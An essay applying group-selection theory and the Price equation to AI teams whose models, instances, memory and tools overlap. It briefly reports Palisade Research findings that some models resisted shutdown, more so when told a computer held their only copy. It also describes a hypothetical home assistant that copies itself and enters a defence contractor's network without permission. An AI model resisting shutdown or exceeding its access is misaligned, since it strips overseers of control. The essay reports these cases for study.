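# Overlapping membership in AI collectives and the problem of group fitness

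## Trait groups, group fitness and the assumption of one group per member

Group selection is natural selection among groups. A trait spreads by group selection when groups with more of it leave more descendants, even if the individuals carrying it do worse than their neighbours within every group. Any kind of selection requires only that members of a population differ in a heritable trait and leave different numbers of offspring because of that difference. An entity's fitness is the expected number of successors it leaves. In this section, an individual's successors are its offspring, while a group's successors can be counted in two ways, described below.

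Biologists developed the theory for animals and plants, but its calculations apply to anything that multiplies at unequal rates, including teams of AI systems that people copy or discard according to their results. One trained AI model can run in many teams at once, whereas the standard biological models place each individual in one group at a time. We can see how much of the theory depends on that restriction only by looking at how a group's fitness is derived from its members' fitness.

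### Wilson's model

Group selection became controversial over altruism. In this literature, an altruist is an individual whose behaviour helps those around it at some cost to its own reproduction, whatever its motives. In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals keep their numbers below what their food supply could support, for the good of the population. Critics replied that an animal that ignored the restraint would leave more young than its neighbours, and its kind would take over. Later models supported the idea only under narrow conditions. Groups had to be small and almost isolated from one another, altruists had to take over some groups by chance, and selfish groups had to die out often enough for altruistic ones to recolonise their habitat.

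The zoologist David Sloan Wilson published a different model in 1975 and made it the core of his doctoral thesis, *A Theory of Group Selection* (Wilson 1976). It starts from the fact that most organisms travel widely only during a short dispersal phase, as seeds, pollen, larvae or adolescents, and spend the rest of their lives in a much smaller space. A caterpillar, for example, lives on one or a few plants, while the butterfly ranges over whole fields. The mating population is therefore large, but organisms feed, compete and escape predators in small local populations within it. Wilson called these local populations trait groups because a given trait has its effects within them.

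The trait-group cycle has four steps. First, individuals settle into groups. Second, each bearer of the trait changes its own fitness by one amount and the fitness of every other member of its group by another. Third, the members reproduce. Finally, everyone leaves, the whole population mixes, and the offspring settle into new groups. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2002), in *Individualist and Multi-level Perspectives on Selection in Structured Populations*, describe a minimal version of the same cycle, in which individuals reproduce by simple copying, the parents die, and the groups dissolve.

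Suppose there are two groups of ten, one with eight altruists and one with two. If p is the share of altruists in a group, a selfish member leaves 1 + 5p offspring and an altruist leaves 5p. Both types leave more offspring in a group with more altruists, but an altruist leaves one fewer than a selfish member of the same group.

| | Group with 8 altruists | Group with 2 altruists | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
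| Altruists before | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Offspring per altruist | 4 | 1 | 3.4 on average |
| Offspring per selfish member | 5 | 2 | 2.6 on average |
| Altruist offspring | 32 | 2 | 34 |
| Selfish offspring | 10 | 16 | 26 |
| Altruists after | 76% | 11% | 57% |

The altruists' share falls within each group but rises overall, because the first group, which contains most of the altruists, produces 42 offspring and the second only 18. The average altruist lives in a group that is 68% altruist, compared with 32% for the average selfish individual.

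Mixing matters because it turns the first group's surplus into a higher share of altruists in the population from which all the new groups form. If the two groups stayed apart permanently, the share of altruists would keep falling in each until none were left, despite the first group's early advantage.

How the new groups form matters just as much. Write f_d for the net effect of an altruist on itself and f_r for its effect on each other member. In the example f_r is 0.5, since one altruist in ten raises p by a tenth, and f_d is −0.5, since the altruist pays 1 and gets 0.5 of its own help back. Wilson derived the condition under which the trait spreads. For groups of equal size it can take this form:

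f_d > f_r × (1 − V)

Here V is the variance in the share of altruists between groups, divided by the variance that random sorting would produce. If all groups have the same share of altruists, V is 0 and a trait spreads only when it helps its bearer more than it helps the other members, which is the traditional rule for individual selection. If every group is purely altruist or purely selfish, V equals the group size and any trait that raises the group's total output spreads. If sorting is random, V is 1 and a trait spreads whenever it raises its bearer's own fitness, even if it helps the other members much more.

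In the worked example V is 3.6, well above the value of 2 at which these altruists would break even. But if the offspring of a large population in this state settled at random into new groups of ten, the altruists would fall from 57% to about 53% in the next round. To keep their gain, the example needs a reason for similar members to settle together in every round. Kinship is one such reason, and it does not require families to stay together. In Wilson's case, insect mothers settle at random, each lays a batch of eggs, and the larvae then mingle freely. With two mothers and five eggs each, a group of ten larvae has V = 5 on average, which is also above the break-even value.

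Theorists call this kind of altruism strong because an individual that switched to it would lose fitness. Altruism is weak when switching to it would not reduce the individual's fitness. Lean and Jones, in *The Evolution of Multispecies Populations*, say that trait-group selection can support only weak altruism, because pooling and redistribution even out the groups. This is true when individuals are redistributed at random, but Wilson's larvae show that it is not true for every way of redistributing them.

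### Group fitness as a sum over members

Kerr and Godfrey-Smith calculate a group's fitness by adding up its members' offspring. A group of ten with i altruists has 10 + 4i offspring, which gives the 42 and the 18 above, so each additional altruist adds four. The altruists' behaviour therefore fits the definition of altruism that Kerr and Godfrey-Smith take from *Unto Others*, a 1998 book by the philosopher Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson: behaviour that lowers an individual's relative fitness within its group and raises the fitness of the group.

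Kerr and Godfrey-Smith also prove that the population can be described without group-level figures. One description uses the number of offspring each type leaves in each kind of group. The other uses each group's total output and the fraction of it that belongs to altruists. Either set of numbers converts exactly into the other, and both give the same 57%. Sober and Wilson accept the equivalence but hold that only the group-level description represents the causes correctly. Gildenhuys (2003), in *The Evolution of Altruism*, disagreed and reinterpreted their model without a force of group selection or a value for group fitness.

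The dispute affects how serious a problem shared members are. If the only goal is to predict the share of altruists, group fitness is unnecessary, and overlap between groups complicates working out who affects whom. Claiming that groups compete, or choosing the better group, requires a fitness value for each one. The conversion calculates this value by assigning each offspring to its parent's single group.

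### The two-level Price equation

The most widely used tool for separating selection among groups from selection inside them is an equation that the theorist George Price published in the early 1970s. It relies on covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. In terms of plain offspring counts, for groups of equal size and offspring that copy their parents exactly, the two-level version is:

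mean fitness × change in average trait = Cov(W_k, Z_k) + E[Cov_k(w, z)]

For each group k, W_k is the average fitness of its members and Z_k is their average trait, here the share of altruists. The first term on the right is between-group selection, which is positive if groups with a larger share of altruists have more offspring per member. The second term is within-group selection. It is the covariance between individual fitness w and individual trait z inside each group, averaged over the groups (E stands for that average).

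In the example, the groups have average fitness 4.2 and 1.8 and altruist shares 0.8 and 0.2. Each group differs from the mean fitness of 3 by 1.2 and from the mean share of 0.5 by 0.3, and the fitter group has the higher share, so the between-group term is 1.2 × 0.3 = +0.36. Within the first group, the average of w times z is 3.2 and the product of their averages is 3.36, so the covariance is −0.16. In the second group it is 0.20 − 0.36, also −0.16. Adding the between-group term and the average within-group covariance gives 0.36 − 0.16 = +0.20. Dividing by the mean fitness of 3 gives a rise of 0.067 in the altruist share, from 50% to about 57%.

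Wade (1985), in *Soft Selection, Hard Selection, Kin Selection, and Group Selection*, used this split to compare several models of structured populations that biologists had treated separately. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, point out, however, that the equation is a statistical identity, true of any set of numbers of the right form. They argue that its terms represent causes only if one adds causal assumptions. For example, suppose that carriers of some trait leave four offspring and everyone else leaves two, regardless of who else is in their group. Groups of ten with eight and two carriers then average 3.6 and 2.4 offspring per member, and the between-group term is +0.18, although no individual has affected any other. Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, calls this pattern hard selection and counts it as individual selection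 only.

The subscript k requires a partition of the population, in which each individual belongs to exactly one group. Because each individual is counted only once, the two terms add up to the change in the whole population. Bourrat (2023), in *Multilevel selection 1, multilevel selection 2, and the Price equation*, states this condition explicitly, placing individuals in "non-overlapping collectives" before deriving anything. Godfrey-Smith (2006) notes in *Local Interaction, Multilevel Selection, and Evolutionary Transitions* that when real groups overlap slightly, anyone using the equation must treat them as if they did not.

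### Two kinds of group fitness

The discussion so far concerns multilevel selection 1, in which a group's fitness is the total or average number of offspring its members leave. In multilevel selection 2, a group's fitness is the number of daughter groups it leaves. If the offspring in the example stayed together and split off in tens, the first group would leave four daughter groups and the second only one, with a few individuals left over in each case. Laboratory studies of group selection often use this second kind. Goodnight describes a 1985 experiment in which each treatment had nine populations of sixteen cress plants. Under selection for large leaves, the three populations with the highest average leaf area each founded three new ones, and the other six were discarded. Goodnight lists a dozen such laboratory studies, on beetles, plants, rats, hens and microbes, and all of them found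 a significant response to selection on groups. Philosophers disagree about whether the two kinds are separate processes. Samir Okasha holds that they are, and that the evolution of many-celled organisms went from the first to the second. Bourrat replies that a group made up of nothing but its members cannot have a long-run fitness independent of theirs, so the two measures describe one process, and researchers use whichever is practical. Both accounts require knowing which individuals make up which group, and this was clear in the cress experiment because each plant grew in only one population.

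### One individual, several groups

Outside the laboratory, no dish separates one group from another, so group selection theory needs a rule for deciding which individuals belong to the same group. In *Unto Others*, Sober and Wilson define a group as a set of individuals that influence one another's fitness with respect to a certain trait but do not influence the fitness of anyone outside the set through that trait. Members need not be related, live in one place or stay together for long. Wilson's trait groups meet this definition. For example, caterpillars on the same plant form a group because one that strips a leaf deprives only the others on that plant of food.

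Because the definition refers to a trait, the same individual can belong to different groups for different traits. For example, a small bird might feed by day in a flock of thirty and huddle by night in a tree hole with four others. Its group for alarm calls is the flock, and its group for huddling is the party in the hole. Wilson's butterfly similarly competes for food on one plant as a caterpillar and looks for mates across a field as an adult. The Price equation still applies in these cases because each trait has its own partition, so one can run the calculation once for alarm calls and again for huddling.

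The difficulty arises with simultaneous membership, when an individual belongs to two or more groups at the same time and for the same trait. For example, a bird in a hedge between two feeding flocks may warn both with a single call. Wilson described something close to this in plants and territorial animals, whose trait groups he called continuous. He wrote that each individual interacts with its immediate neighbours and is the centre of its own trait group, so it also belongs to several of its neighbours' groups. He expected his results to generalise to such populations, but his equations cover only discrete groups. Godfrey-Smith denies that these overlapping neighbourhoods are groups that selection could act on.

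A small change to the worked example produces the problem. One group still has eight altruists and the other two, but one altruist is now a full member of both, so there are nineteen individuals instead of twenty. It helps each group as much as an ordinary altruist would, so nobody else's fitness changes. It has five offspring, four from its membership of the first group and one from its membership of the second. The population again has 60 offspring, but if all five are counted in both groups, the first has 43 and the second 22, a total of 65.

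Assigning the shared altruist to only one group avoids the double counting. With groups weighted by size, the Price equation gives between-group selection of +0.41 and within-group selection of −0.12 if the altruist is assigned to the first group. If it is assigned to the second, between-group selection is +0.29 and within-group selection is almost zero. The total is +0.29 in both cases because the same individuals left the same offspring. Under the first assignment, altruism lowers its bearers' fitness within groups and survives through competition between groups, whereas under the second it has almost no disadvantage within groups. Splitting the altruist between the groups would give other figures, depending on the shares. Even a complete record of who left how many offspring therefore does not determine which group a member of both should be counted in.

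## When a model, an instance or a tool belongs to several teams

The altruist in two groups was one individual with one set of offspring, but when an AI system works in several teams, it is less clear what the individual is. A model is a set of trained weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to input. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own context (the text it is working from) and sometimes its own memory. A tool is a service or program that instances call, such as a search server or a code runner. A team is a set of instances and tools that work together and are judged by their joint result. Here, an instance's successors are the instances that its operator starts in the next period based on its results.

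### Four situations that look alike

Membership is serial when an instance works for one team and later for another. The instance has only one team at any moment, so one can calculate selection separately for each period. This mainly requires good records. If an instance fixes a bug in May and moves to another team before users notice the improvement in June, the credit belongs to the team it worked for in May.

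Membership can also differ by trait. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot Memory stores repository facts and user preferences for three coding products: an agent that writes code, a reviewer that checks it, and a command-line assistant. All three can use facts about a repository (a project's collection of code), such as how to build the software, but the reviewer does not use the preferences of individual users. The three products therefore form one group for repository facts, while only two of them share a group for preferences. The groups for any single trait still do not overlap.

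Membership is simultaneous when one long-running agent handles bug reports for two teams at once and keeps both teams' messages in a single context. What it learns from one team changes what it does for the other. Its results count towards both teams, which causes the same double counting as in the example of the bird in the hedge.

In the fourth situation, many teams use the same model, but each team runs its own instances. This need not involve any overlap in membership, though people often describe it as one AI working everywhere at once.

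### Why a widely used model is like a genotype

Suppose that a hundred teams of ten each include one instance of the same model. If instances are the members, the model is a type, and its hundred instances resemble a hundred organisms with the same genotype. Altruism was also a type in the earlier example. It occurred in more than one group, but each altruist belonged to one group and had its own offspring. Each instance likewise has one team and one set of successors, so the Price equation applies as before.

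*The Pando Problem*, an essay on AI individuality, compares AIs to Pando, an aspen grove whose many trunks share one genotype and one root system. The essay asks whether a clone planted elsewhere would still count as part of Pando. For group fitness, the roots matter more than the genes, because a trunk can draw water through roots it shares with its neighbours, while a cutting in another valley neither helps nor harms the grove. Instances that share only their weights are like such cuttings.

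Instances of the same model make the same mistakes, so their teams' results are correlated even if no instance influences another team. Similarly, a frost can kill every plant with a certain gene in ten separate fields without any plant harming a plant in another field. One can check for influence by stopping the instance in one team and seeing whether the other teams' results change. Similarity between instances instead affects V, the measure of how unevenly a type is spread across groups. In the example, the same model makes up 10% of every team, so V is 0. Without variation in the model's share, competition among teams can neither favour nor penalise it.

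Each organism carries its own genes, whereas instances can share hardware. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) note in *Where is the Mind?* that a single GPU (the kind of chip that runs most large models) can process many conversations in parallel. But the weights stay fixed while instances run, so sharing them passes nothing from one conversation to another.

Each conversation also has a private working state, made up of intermediate results that the language model stores for every piece of text it reads or writes and reuses at later steps. Beckmann and Butlin tested the effect of this state in Qwen 3 32B, an open model, using a conversation in which it had come to speak as a conscious being. They shifted part of the stored state by about 15% towards the model's usual assistant character and left the text unchanged. Asked ten times who it was, the unedited version always answered that it was a "ghost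 in the machine", and the edited version always answered that it was a language model. This was a small, preliminary test on one model, but it shows that two instances with the same weights and text can behave differently because their private states differ.

### How overlap returns

Agents that share a memory can influence one another's work. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) gives the example of a reviewer that notices that a version number must match in three files. It stores this fact, and the next agent that changes one of the files knows to change the other two. In GitHub's controlled trials with users, developers accepted 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it did not. Positive feedback on the reviewer's comments was 77% with memory and 75% without. The trials did not separate the benefit of a product's own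 stored facts from the benefit of facts that other products stored. Agents can also use a repository's stored facts only in that repository, so this influence does not extend to others.

A persistent agent or tool server that serves many teams is a second source of overlap. A tool such as a code runner counts as a member if its operator copies, keeps or replaces it according to results, because it then has a fitness of its own. It belongs to every team that calls it. A code runner that stays in place whatever the teams achieve is instead part of their environment, as a plant is for the caterpillars on it.

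Training can also connect teams that otherwise never interact. The software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on its users' reactions. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, Cursor collects interactions, converts them into rewards (for instance, based on whether a user kept a suggested edit), updates the weights, tests the result and releases it, as often as every five hours. For an earlier model that suggests code as people type, Cursor reported that releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting default model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one.

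The comparison with a genotype no longer holds under such a cycle. The simple Price equation assumed that offspring copy their parents exactly, but the next instance in one team runs on weights that users in every other team have helped to change, as if each plant inherited from all the plants of its type. The instances remain separate between updates, and the overlap is in what their successors inherit. Cursor is also exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations, which would reduce this overlap if each organisation had its own weights.

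### One coding model in three products

A company might use one coding model in three products: a writer that produces code, a reviewer that checks it, and a helper that answers questions in the command line. In one month, the company runs 40 writer instances, 20 reviewers and 40 helpers. The next month, based on their results, it starts 60 writers and the same number of reviewers and helpers as before.

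If instances are the members, the three teams don't overlap, and their 60, 20 and 40 successors add up to the 120 new instances. If the model is the member, the teams overlap completely, because the same single individual belongs to all three. It has 120 successors, and counting them fully in each team gives a total of 360 for the same month of work.

Now suppose the products share a memory, and the reviewers' notes account for 10 of the 60 new writers. Writing the notes takes time, so the reviewers earn 20 successors instead of 22. The notes therefore raise the company's total from 112 to 120 but lower the reviewers' own. A manager who ranked products by their own growth would favour reviewers that took no notes.

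The instance count doesn't show this problem, because 60, 20 and 40 still add up to 120. Sober and Wilson define a group as individuals that affect one another's fitness and nobody else's. Under this definition, the reviewers and writers form a single group of 60 for note-taking, so the product boundaries are the wrong ones for that trait.

| What the company counts | Number of members | What overlaps |
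|---|---|---|
| The model | 1 | The model belongs to all three teams |
| Instances with separate contexts | 100 | Nothing |
| Instances with a shared memory | 100 | Notes from one team change another team's results |
| Instances plus one shared test server | 101 | The server belongs to all three teams |
| Instances retrained on everyone's feedback | 100 | Nothing between updates; all three teams shape the next weights |

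The last row can also mislead a manager. If most of the feedback comes from the writer's users, the 40 new helpers may run on weights that suit writing code better than answering questions. The helper team would then be the same size as before, but its new instances would not closely resemble the ones whose work earned it that size.

### How lawyers and philosophers count AIs

The choice between counting one member and counting a hundred also matters for legal liability. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical home assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection, consults models from other companies, and ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. A court would have to know which AI did what before it could hold anyone responsible.

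Arbel and colleagues divide the task in two. "Thin" identity connects each action to a human who may have to answer for it. "Thick" identity sorts the AIs themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, because a penalty deters an agent only if it sets back that agent's goals. They give the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. If everyone blames Anna for whatever either twin does, and Betty does not care about Anna, punishment will never deter Betty, so the law must treat them as two agents. If both are content whenever either gets what she wants, punishing one achieves little, so the law must treat them as one. By this standard, seventeen copies that pursue the same goal count as one agent, unless each wants to achieve the goal personally, in which case they count as seventeen.

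But goals are hard to observe. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. When Palisade told models that a computer held their only copy and that they would never run again if shut down, models that already resisted shutdown resisted more. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. The warning may instead have just made the shutdown sound more serious, so the result is weak evidence about where one agent ends.

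Their solution doesn't require inspecting goals. They propose an "A-corp", a registered company that humans own and AIs run. An AI manager holds a secret digital key that lets it spend the company's money and sign contracts, and it can give other AIs limited permissions. A manager that shares control with AIs whose goals conflict with its own risks losing the company's assets. Arbel and colleagues expect careful managers to avoid sharing control with such AIs, and careless A-corps to run out of money and disappear, leaving those that pursue coherent goals. The idea has some political relevance, since Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill in May 2026 to allow companies run entirely by AI agents, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026).

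An A-corp gives every authorised action one owner, but it doesn't limit each AI to one group. A single instance could hold permissions from two A-corps, with each signed action belonging to only one of them. That may be enough for liability, but fitness also depends on who benefits, and an action signed for one company can help another, as the reviewers' notes helped the writers. The argument from selection is also incomplete, because the failure of badly run A-corps produces lasting change only if new ones resemble the survivors. Arbel and colleagues suggest that developers will improve their models and that users and AIs will learn from failures. Good management could spread in these ways, but there would be no clear way to count one A-corp's successors.

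Beckmann and Butlin look for minds, or something like minds, rather than legally useful agents, and they compare several candidates. A physical instance is hardware running a model. Because one GPU handles many conversations, a single physical instance can serve many teams. A virtual instance is the model's activity in one conversation, whichever machines run it. They consider this the strongest of the existing proposals, because the stored working state connects each step of a conversation to the earlier ones. Under this proposal, as when counting instances, separate conversations do not overlap.

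In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers ties the AI to a conversation's memory thread. The two accounts differ when a product switches models halfway through a conversation, for example from a fast model to one that reasons at length. On the thread view, the same AI continues. Beckmann and Butlin would count two, because the new model cannot use the old one's stored state and must build its own from the transcript. In their example, a model has planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit", but a replacement that sees only the words so far might choose "habit". A team that judges whole conversations can score threads more easily, but each score then combines the work of two models that the operator may want to compare.

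Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously two views based on personas, stable characters that a model can adopt. On one view, a mind is the machinery in a running model that produces a given persona, wherever that persona appears. The coding model's assistant persona would then be one mind working in all three products. On the other view, each stretch of a conversation with a single persona is a separate mind, so there is no overlap. A familiar style does not show which view is right. Loi (2026) argues in *This Is So Claude!* that people may recognise a real character in a model's responses without identifying any particular AI, since different systems can have the same character.

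*Counting (on) large language models* (Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt, 2026) proposes four levels at which to count language models, partly by analogy with software. For selection, counting at several levels works better than looking for one true unit, as long as each calculation uses only one level. The relevant level depends on what the operator copies and discards. A company that starts and stops instances should count instances and treat the model as their type. A company that keeps or retires long-running agents, each with its own memory, should count those agents. A mind or a legal person may have other boundaries, but that would not make either count wrong.

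### Rival and non-rival membership

When a member belongs to several teams, it matters whether the teams compete for it. Membership is rival if serving one team leaves less capacity for another, and non-rival if it doesn't. The same animal can be shared in both ways: the flocks on either side of the hedge can both use the bird's alarm call without loss, but it can't spend the same hour finding food with both.

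AI teams have less need to compete for members than animal groups do, because models can be copied. A team that wants a model another team is using can start its own instance, while a flock that wants another flock's bird has to wait for it or take it. The copy has the model's skills from the start, whereas an animal's offspring must grow and may not closely resemble its parent. Copying an agent's memory along with its weights can also split a shared agent into two, each with its own team from then on.

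The copies still need hardware. This is central to the argument of Arbel and colleagues, who note that an AI cannot run without computing power and that a copy that draws on the original's assets leaves less for the original. If the coding company has room for exactly 120 instances, 10 more writers mean 10 fewer reviewers or helpers, so the teams compete even if they share no memory or tools. With spare hardware, the company could add the 10 writers without taking instances from the other teams.

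A test server with a queue is rival when busy and nearly non-rival when idle. Any number of agents can read the same stored fact, but GitHub's system places the most recent facts in an agent's prompt, and when space is short, new facts from one product can push out older ones that another product needs. Products can also compete through training. If one product's users reward short answers and another's reward long ones, training a single set of weights on both may require a compromise, however many copies the company can afford to run.

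Rivalry, where one team's use leaves less for the others, makes a shared member easier to divide. A bird that spends three hours with one flock and one hour with another has a natural split of three quarters and one quarter, and a log of computing time gives a similar split for an agent. These shares measure the time each team received, which may differ from the benefit. A stored fact is not rival, so three teams can each use it in full, and it has no such split.

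## Whether overlapping groups can have a fitness of their own

Splitting a shared member between two groups makes sense only if each group has a fitness of its own. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in papers from 2006 and 2008 that groups have such a fitness only when they divide the population with little or no overlap. His argument concerns multilevel selection 1, where a group's fitness comes from its members' successors. Here an organism's successors are its offspring, and an agent's successors are the instances its operator starts in the next period because of the agent's results.

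We can apply the argument to AI by treating the nineteen individuals in the earlier example as agents. A billing team and a search team have ten members each. Eight members of the billing team and two of the search team write notes that help their teammates but reduce the writers' own results. One of these note-writers is a bug-handling agent that belongs to both teams. As before, the agents have 60 successors, five of which are the bug-handling agent's. If both teams count those five, the billing team's total is 43 and the search team's is 22.

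### Influence as the basis for groups

For groups to compete, there must be at least two of them, and each individual must belong to only one. The relation "is in the same group as" then has three properties. It is reflexive, so Ann is in the same group as herself. It is symmetric, so if Ann is in Bob's group, Bob is in Ann's. It is transitive, so if Ann is in Bob's group and Bob is in Carol's, Ann is in Carol's. A relation sorts a population into separate sets if and only if it has all three properties.

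Godfrey-Smith adds that the sets must not be arbitrary, so some biological fact must determine which individuals share a group. In models of altruism, that fact is influence on fitness, so the relation "has its fitness affected by the character of" must have the same three properties. The relation has them for Wilson's caterpillars, because each caterpillar affects its own fitness and that of the others on its plant, but not that of caterpillars elsewhere.

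In the two teams of agents, direct effects are not transitive. A billing agent affects the bug agent, and the bug agent affects a search agent, but the billing agent does not directly affect the search agent.

Symmetry can also fail, and Godfrey-Smith discusses such a case in the 2008 paper. In the coding company, influence would run one way if the reviewers' notes helped the writers but nothing the writers did affected the reviewers. By this standard, the reviewers and writers would not form a group, even though the notes connect them.

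The argument counts only direct effects on absolute fitness, the number of successors an agent leaves. If it counted relative fitness, the whole population would be one group, because an agent that leaves more successors reduces every other agent's share of the next generation. A limit on hardware makes this distinction harder to apply, because agents that never interact can then reduce one another's absolute numbers. One would then have to examine the results the operator bases its decision on, before the limit takes effect.

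### A grid of neighbours

Godfrey-Smith compares two populations in which each organism interacts with four others. In one, the organisms form separate groups of five. In the other, they occupy the squares of a grid, and each affects the four organisms whose squares share an edge with its own. Both populations then reproduce, mix and settle again. On the grid, influence is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive. In a row of three organisms, the left one affects the middle one and the middle one affects the right one, but the left does not affect the right. Any boundary across the grid separates some organisms that affect each other.

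One possible repair is to put two organisms in the same group whenever a chain of neighbours connects them. This makes the relation transitive, but such chains connect all the organisms on the grid, so there is only one group and no other group for it to compete with. The same repair merges the billing and search teams into one team of nineteen.

Another repair is to centre a cross-shaped group on each organism and its four neighbours, following Wilson's continuous trait groups. Each organism then belongs to five groups, its own and its neighbours', so its offspring are counted five times. If 100 organisms on a grid without edges leave 300 offspring, the groups' totals add up to 1,500.

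Dividing every total by five would correct the sum, but a group's total would still depend on organisms outside the group. Suppose that a selfish organism leaves two offspring plus one for each altruist among its neighbours, while an altruist leaves one plus the same bonus. In a cross with a selfish organism at the centre and four altruists around it, the central organism leaves six offspring. Each of the four altruists has three neighbours outside the cross. If the eight organisms just outside the cross are all altruists, each altruist inside leaves four offspring, and the cross has a total of 22. If those eight are all selfish, each altruist inside leaves only one, and the total is 10.

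In the agent example, no single divisor would correct even the sum, because some agents count in more groups than others. Each of the nine agents that work only on billing would be the centre of a group made up of the billing team, and each of the nine that work only on search would be the centre of a group made up of the search team. The bug agent would be the centre of a group of all nineteen. Each agent with one team would therefore count in ten groups, and the bug agent in nineteen.

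Godfrey-Smith accepts that someone might still build a formal account of selection within and between crosses. But that account would have as many groups as individuals, and it would give up the idea of dividing individuals among competing groups. In 2006 he knew of nobody who had tried the calculation.

### Altruism without groups

Altruism can still evolve on a grid. Suppose half the organisms are altruists, and altruists have three altruistic neighbours on average while selfish organisms have one. Under the same rules, altruists leave four offspring on average and selfish organisms three, so the altruists' share rises from 50% to 57%, about as much as in the two groups of ten. Godfrey-Smith concludes that strong altruism depends on correlation, meaning that altruists tend to interact with other altruists, which doesn't require group boundaries. He notes that the biologist W. D. Hamilton,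 whose 1975 paper many people read as an endorsement of multilevel selection, made the same point about populations without groups.

A later model by Godfrey-Smith and Benjamin Kerr, in *Selection in ephemeral networks* (2009), covers both separate groups and networks without boundaries. If fitness effects in the model do not rise linearly with the number of altruists, and individuals do not meet at random, altruists and selfish types can coexist stably. The outcome can also depend on how common altruists were at the start.

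Even if neighbourhoods are not groups, they can still be part of each individual's circumstances. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith call a description that treats them this way contextual, and one that uses the groups' outputs collective. When groups are separate, each description can be converted into the other, and Kerr and Godfrey-Smith recommend switching between them because each makes some facts easier to see. For example, altruism defined as raising the group's output is simple to describe in collective terms, while a different definition, on which every individual does better with more altruists around it, is simple in contextual terms.

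Switching between descriptions can also help with a single collective. The cells of a human population divide almost perfectly into bodies, so a collective description suits them. But a cell at the edge of a developing body meets different conditions from one in the middle, which can make genetically identical cells specialise. Explaining this requires a contextual description of which cells are next to which.

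Godfrey-Smith accepts only the contextual description for the grid. The conversion between the descriptions fails for the two agent teams because the bug agent's five successors depend on both teams. A contextual description can include this dependence, and it correctly gives 34 successors to the note-writers and 26 to the other agents. But the teams' outputs can't be calculated from it until someone decides how to assign the five successors to the teams.

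### How much overlap is slight

Godfrey-Smith accepts either a perfect partition or "at least an approximation to this situation", which he describes as groups with fairly clear boundaries, strong influence among all members, and some overlap. He does not say how much overlap is allowed. The table below shows two ways of measuring overlap between two teams of ten in which each member affects every teammate. A link is a pair of individuals that affect each other.

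| Shared members | Individuals counted twice | Links of a team's members that lead outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| 1 | 1 of 19 | 17% |
| 3 | 3 of 17 | 32% |
| 5 | 5 of 15 | 36% |
| 9 | 9 of 11 | 17% |

In a cross on the grid, 75% of the links lead outside, well above any of these figures. By either measure, the billing and search teams are close to a partition. But the percentage of outside links is the same whether the teams share one member or nine, because two teams with nine members in common are almost a single team. Counting links alone therefore can't show that overlap is slight.

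A single shared member can greatly change between-group selection. It falls from +0.41 to +0.29 if the bug agent, one of nineteen agents, counts towards the search team instead of the billing team. This happens because the two teams have such different shares of note-writers. If each team had five note-writers, the bug agent's assignment would not matter, but there would also be almost no selection between the teams. Overlap is therefore the biggest problem in populations where selection between groups could be strong.

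Whether an overlap is small enough to ignore depends on the conclusion being drawn. A practical test is to assign the shared members to groups in every reasonable way and see which conclusions always hold. In this example, between-group selection favours note-writing whichever team the bug agent is assigned to. The claim that note-writers lose out within their teams fails the test, because their disadvantage almost disappears if the bug agent is assigned to the search team.

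### Groups without boundaries

In *Master Class*, a published conversation with the philosopher Jonathan Birch, Wilson defends the broad definition of groups that includes his continuous trait groups. He argues that theorists favour groups with sharp boundaries because the mathematics is easier. Naturalists did not think the boundaries essential, and Wynne-Edwards himself described populations without them. In his view, a group depends on who interacts with whom, so siblings that help only one another form a group whether they live apart from other families or live among them and recognise their kin.

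Wilson wants a definition broad enough to cover every case in which altruism evolves despite a local disadvantage. He repeats a summary from a 2007 paper with the biologist E. O. Wilson: "Selfishness beats altruism within groups. Altruistic groups beat selfish groups." Birch points out that such a broad definition requires counting two players as a group even if they meet only once.

The summary fails when groups overlap. One cross-shaped group has an altruist at the centre, surrounded by three altruists and one selfish organism whose other neighbours are all selfish. The central altruist leaves four offspring and the selfish organism leaves three, so an altruist does better than a selfish member of its own group. Similarly, the bug agent has five successors, while each search agent that writes no notes has two. The comparison within the search team includes what the bug agent gains from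 its other team.

Wilson could reply that a selfish organism would still leave more offspring than an altruist with exactly the same neighbours. That is true on the grid, and it preserves the idea that altruists are at a local disadvantage. But a contextual description already compares individuals in the same circumstances, and this comparison doesn't give either team a fitness.

Besides boundaries, population structure includes how far offspring disperse. Wilson notes that many plants drop their seeds nearby, so the offspring of a patch of altruists compete mainly with one another, which can cancel the benefit of altruism. Godfrey-Smith's grid leaves this out because everyone mixes after each round. An operator that reserves a fixed number of machines for each team creates a similar problem, since the most productive team has no room to grow.

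Samir Okasha relies more on statistics than on a definition of groups. He prefers contextual analysis, a regression of individual fitness on the individual's own trait and the traits of those around it, to the Price equation. As Godfrey-Smith reads him, Okasha holds that this method can detect a kind of group selection even among neighbours without boundaries. On the grid described above, it would show that altruism reduces its bearer's offspring by one and that each altruistic neighbour adds one, which are real effects of the social environment.

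Whether they count as group selection depends on how the term is defined. For the two agent teams, a regression could show how much an agent gains from having note-writers around it, if the bug agent's surroundings include both teams. A manager could use the result to encourage note-writing, but not to determine which team had the higher fitness, because the regression explains the success of agents and assigns no output to teams.

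### Degrees of grouping and degrees of membership

In *Kin Selection, Group Selection, and the Varieties of Population Structure*, Birch (2017) treats the difference between kin selection and group selection as one of degree, which avoids a yes-or-no answer. He places populations in a space with two dimensions, K and G. K measures how far kinship explains the genetic similarity between interacting individuals. G measures how far the population consists of real, lasting groups. G is 1 for separate groups that stay isolated for long periods and 0 for a population with no structure, and most real populations fall in between.

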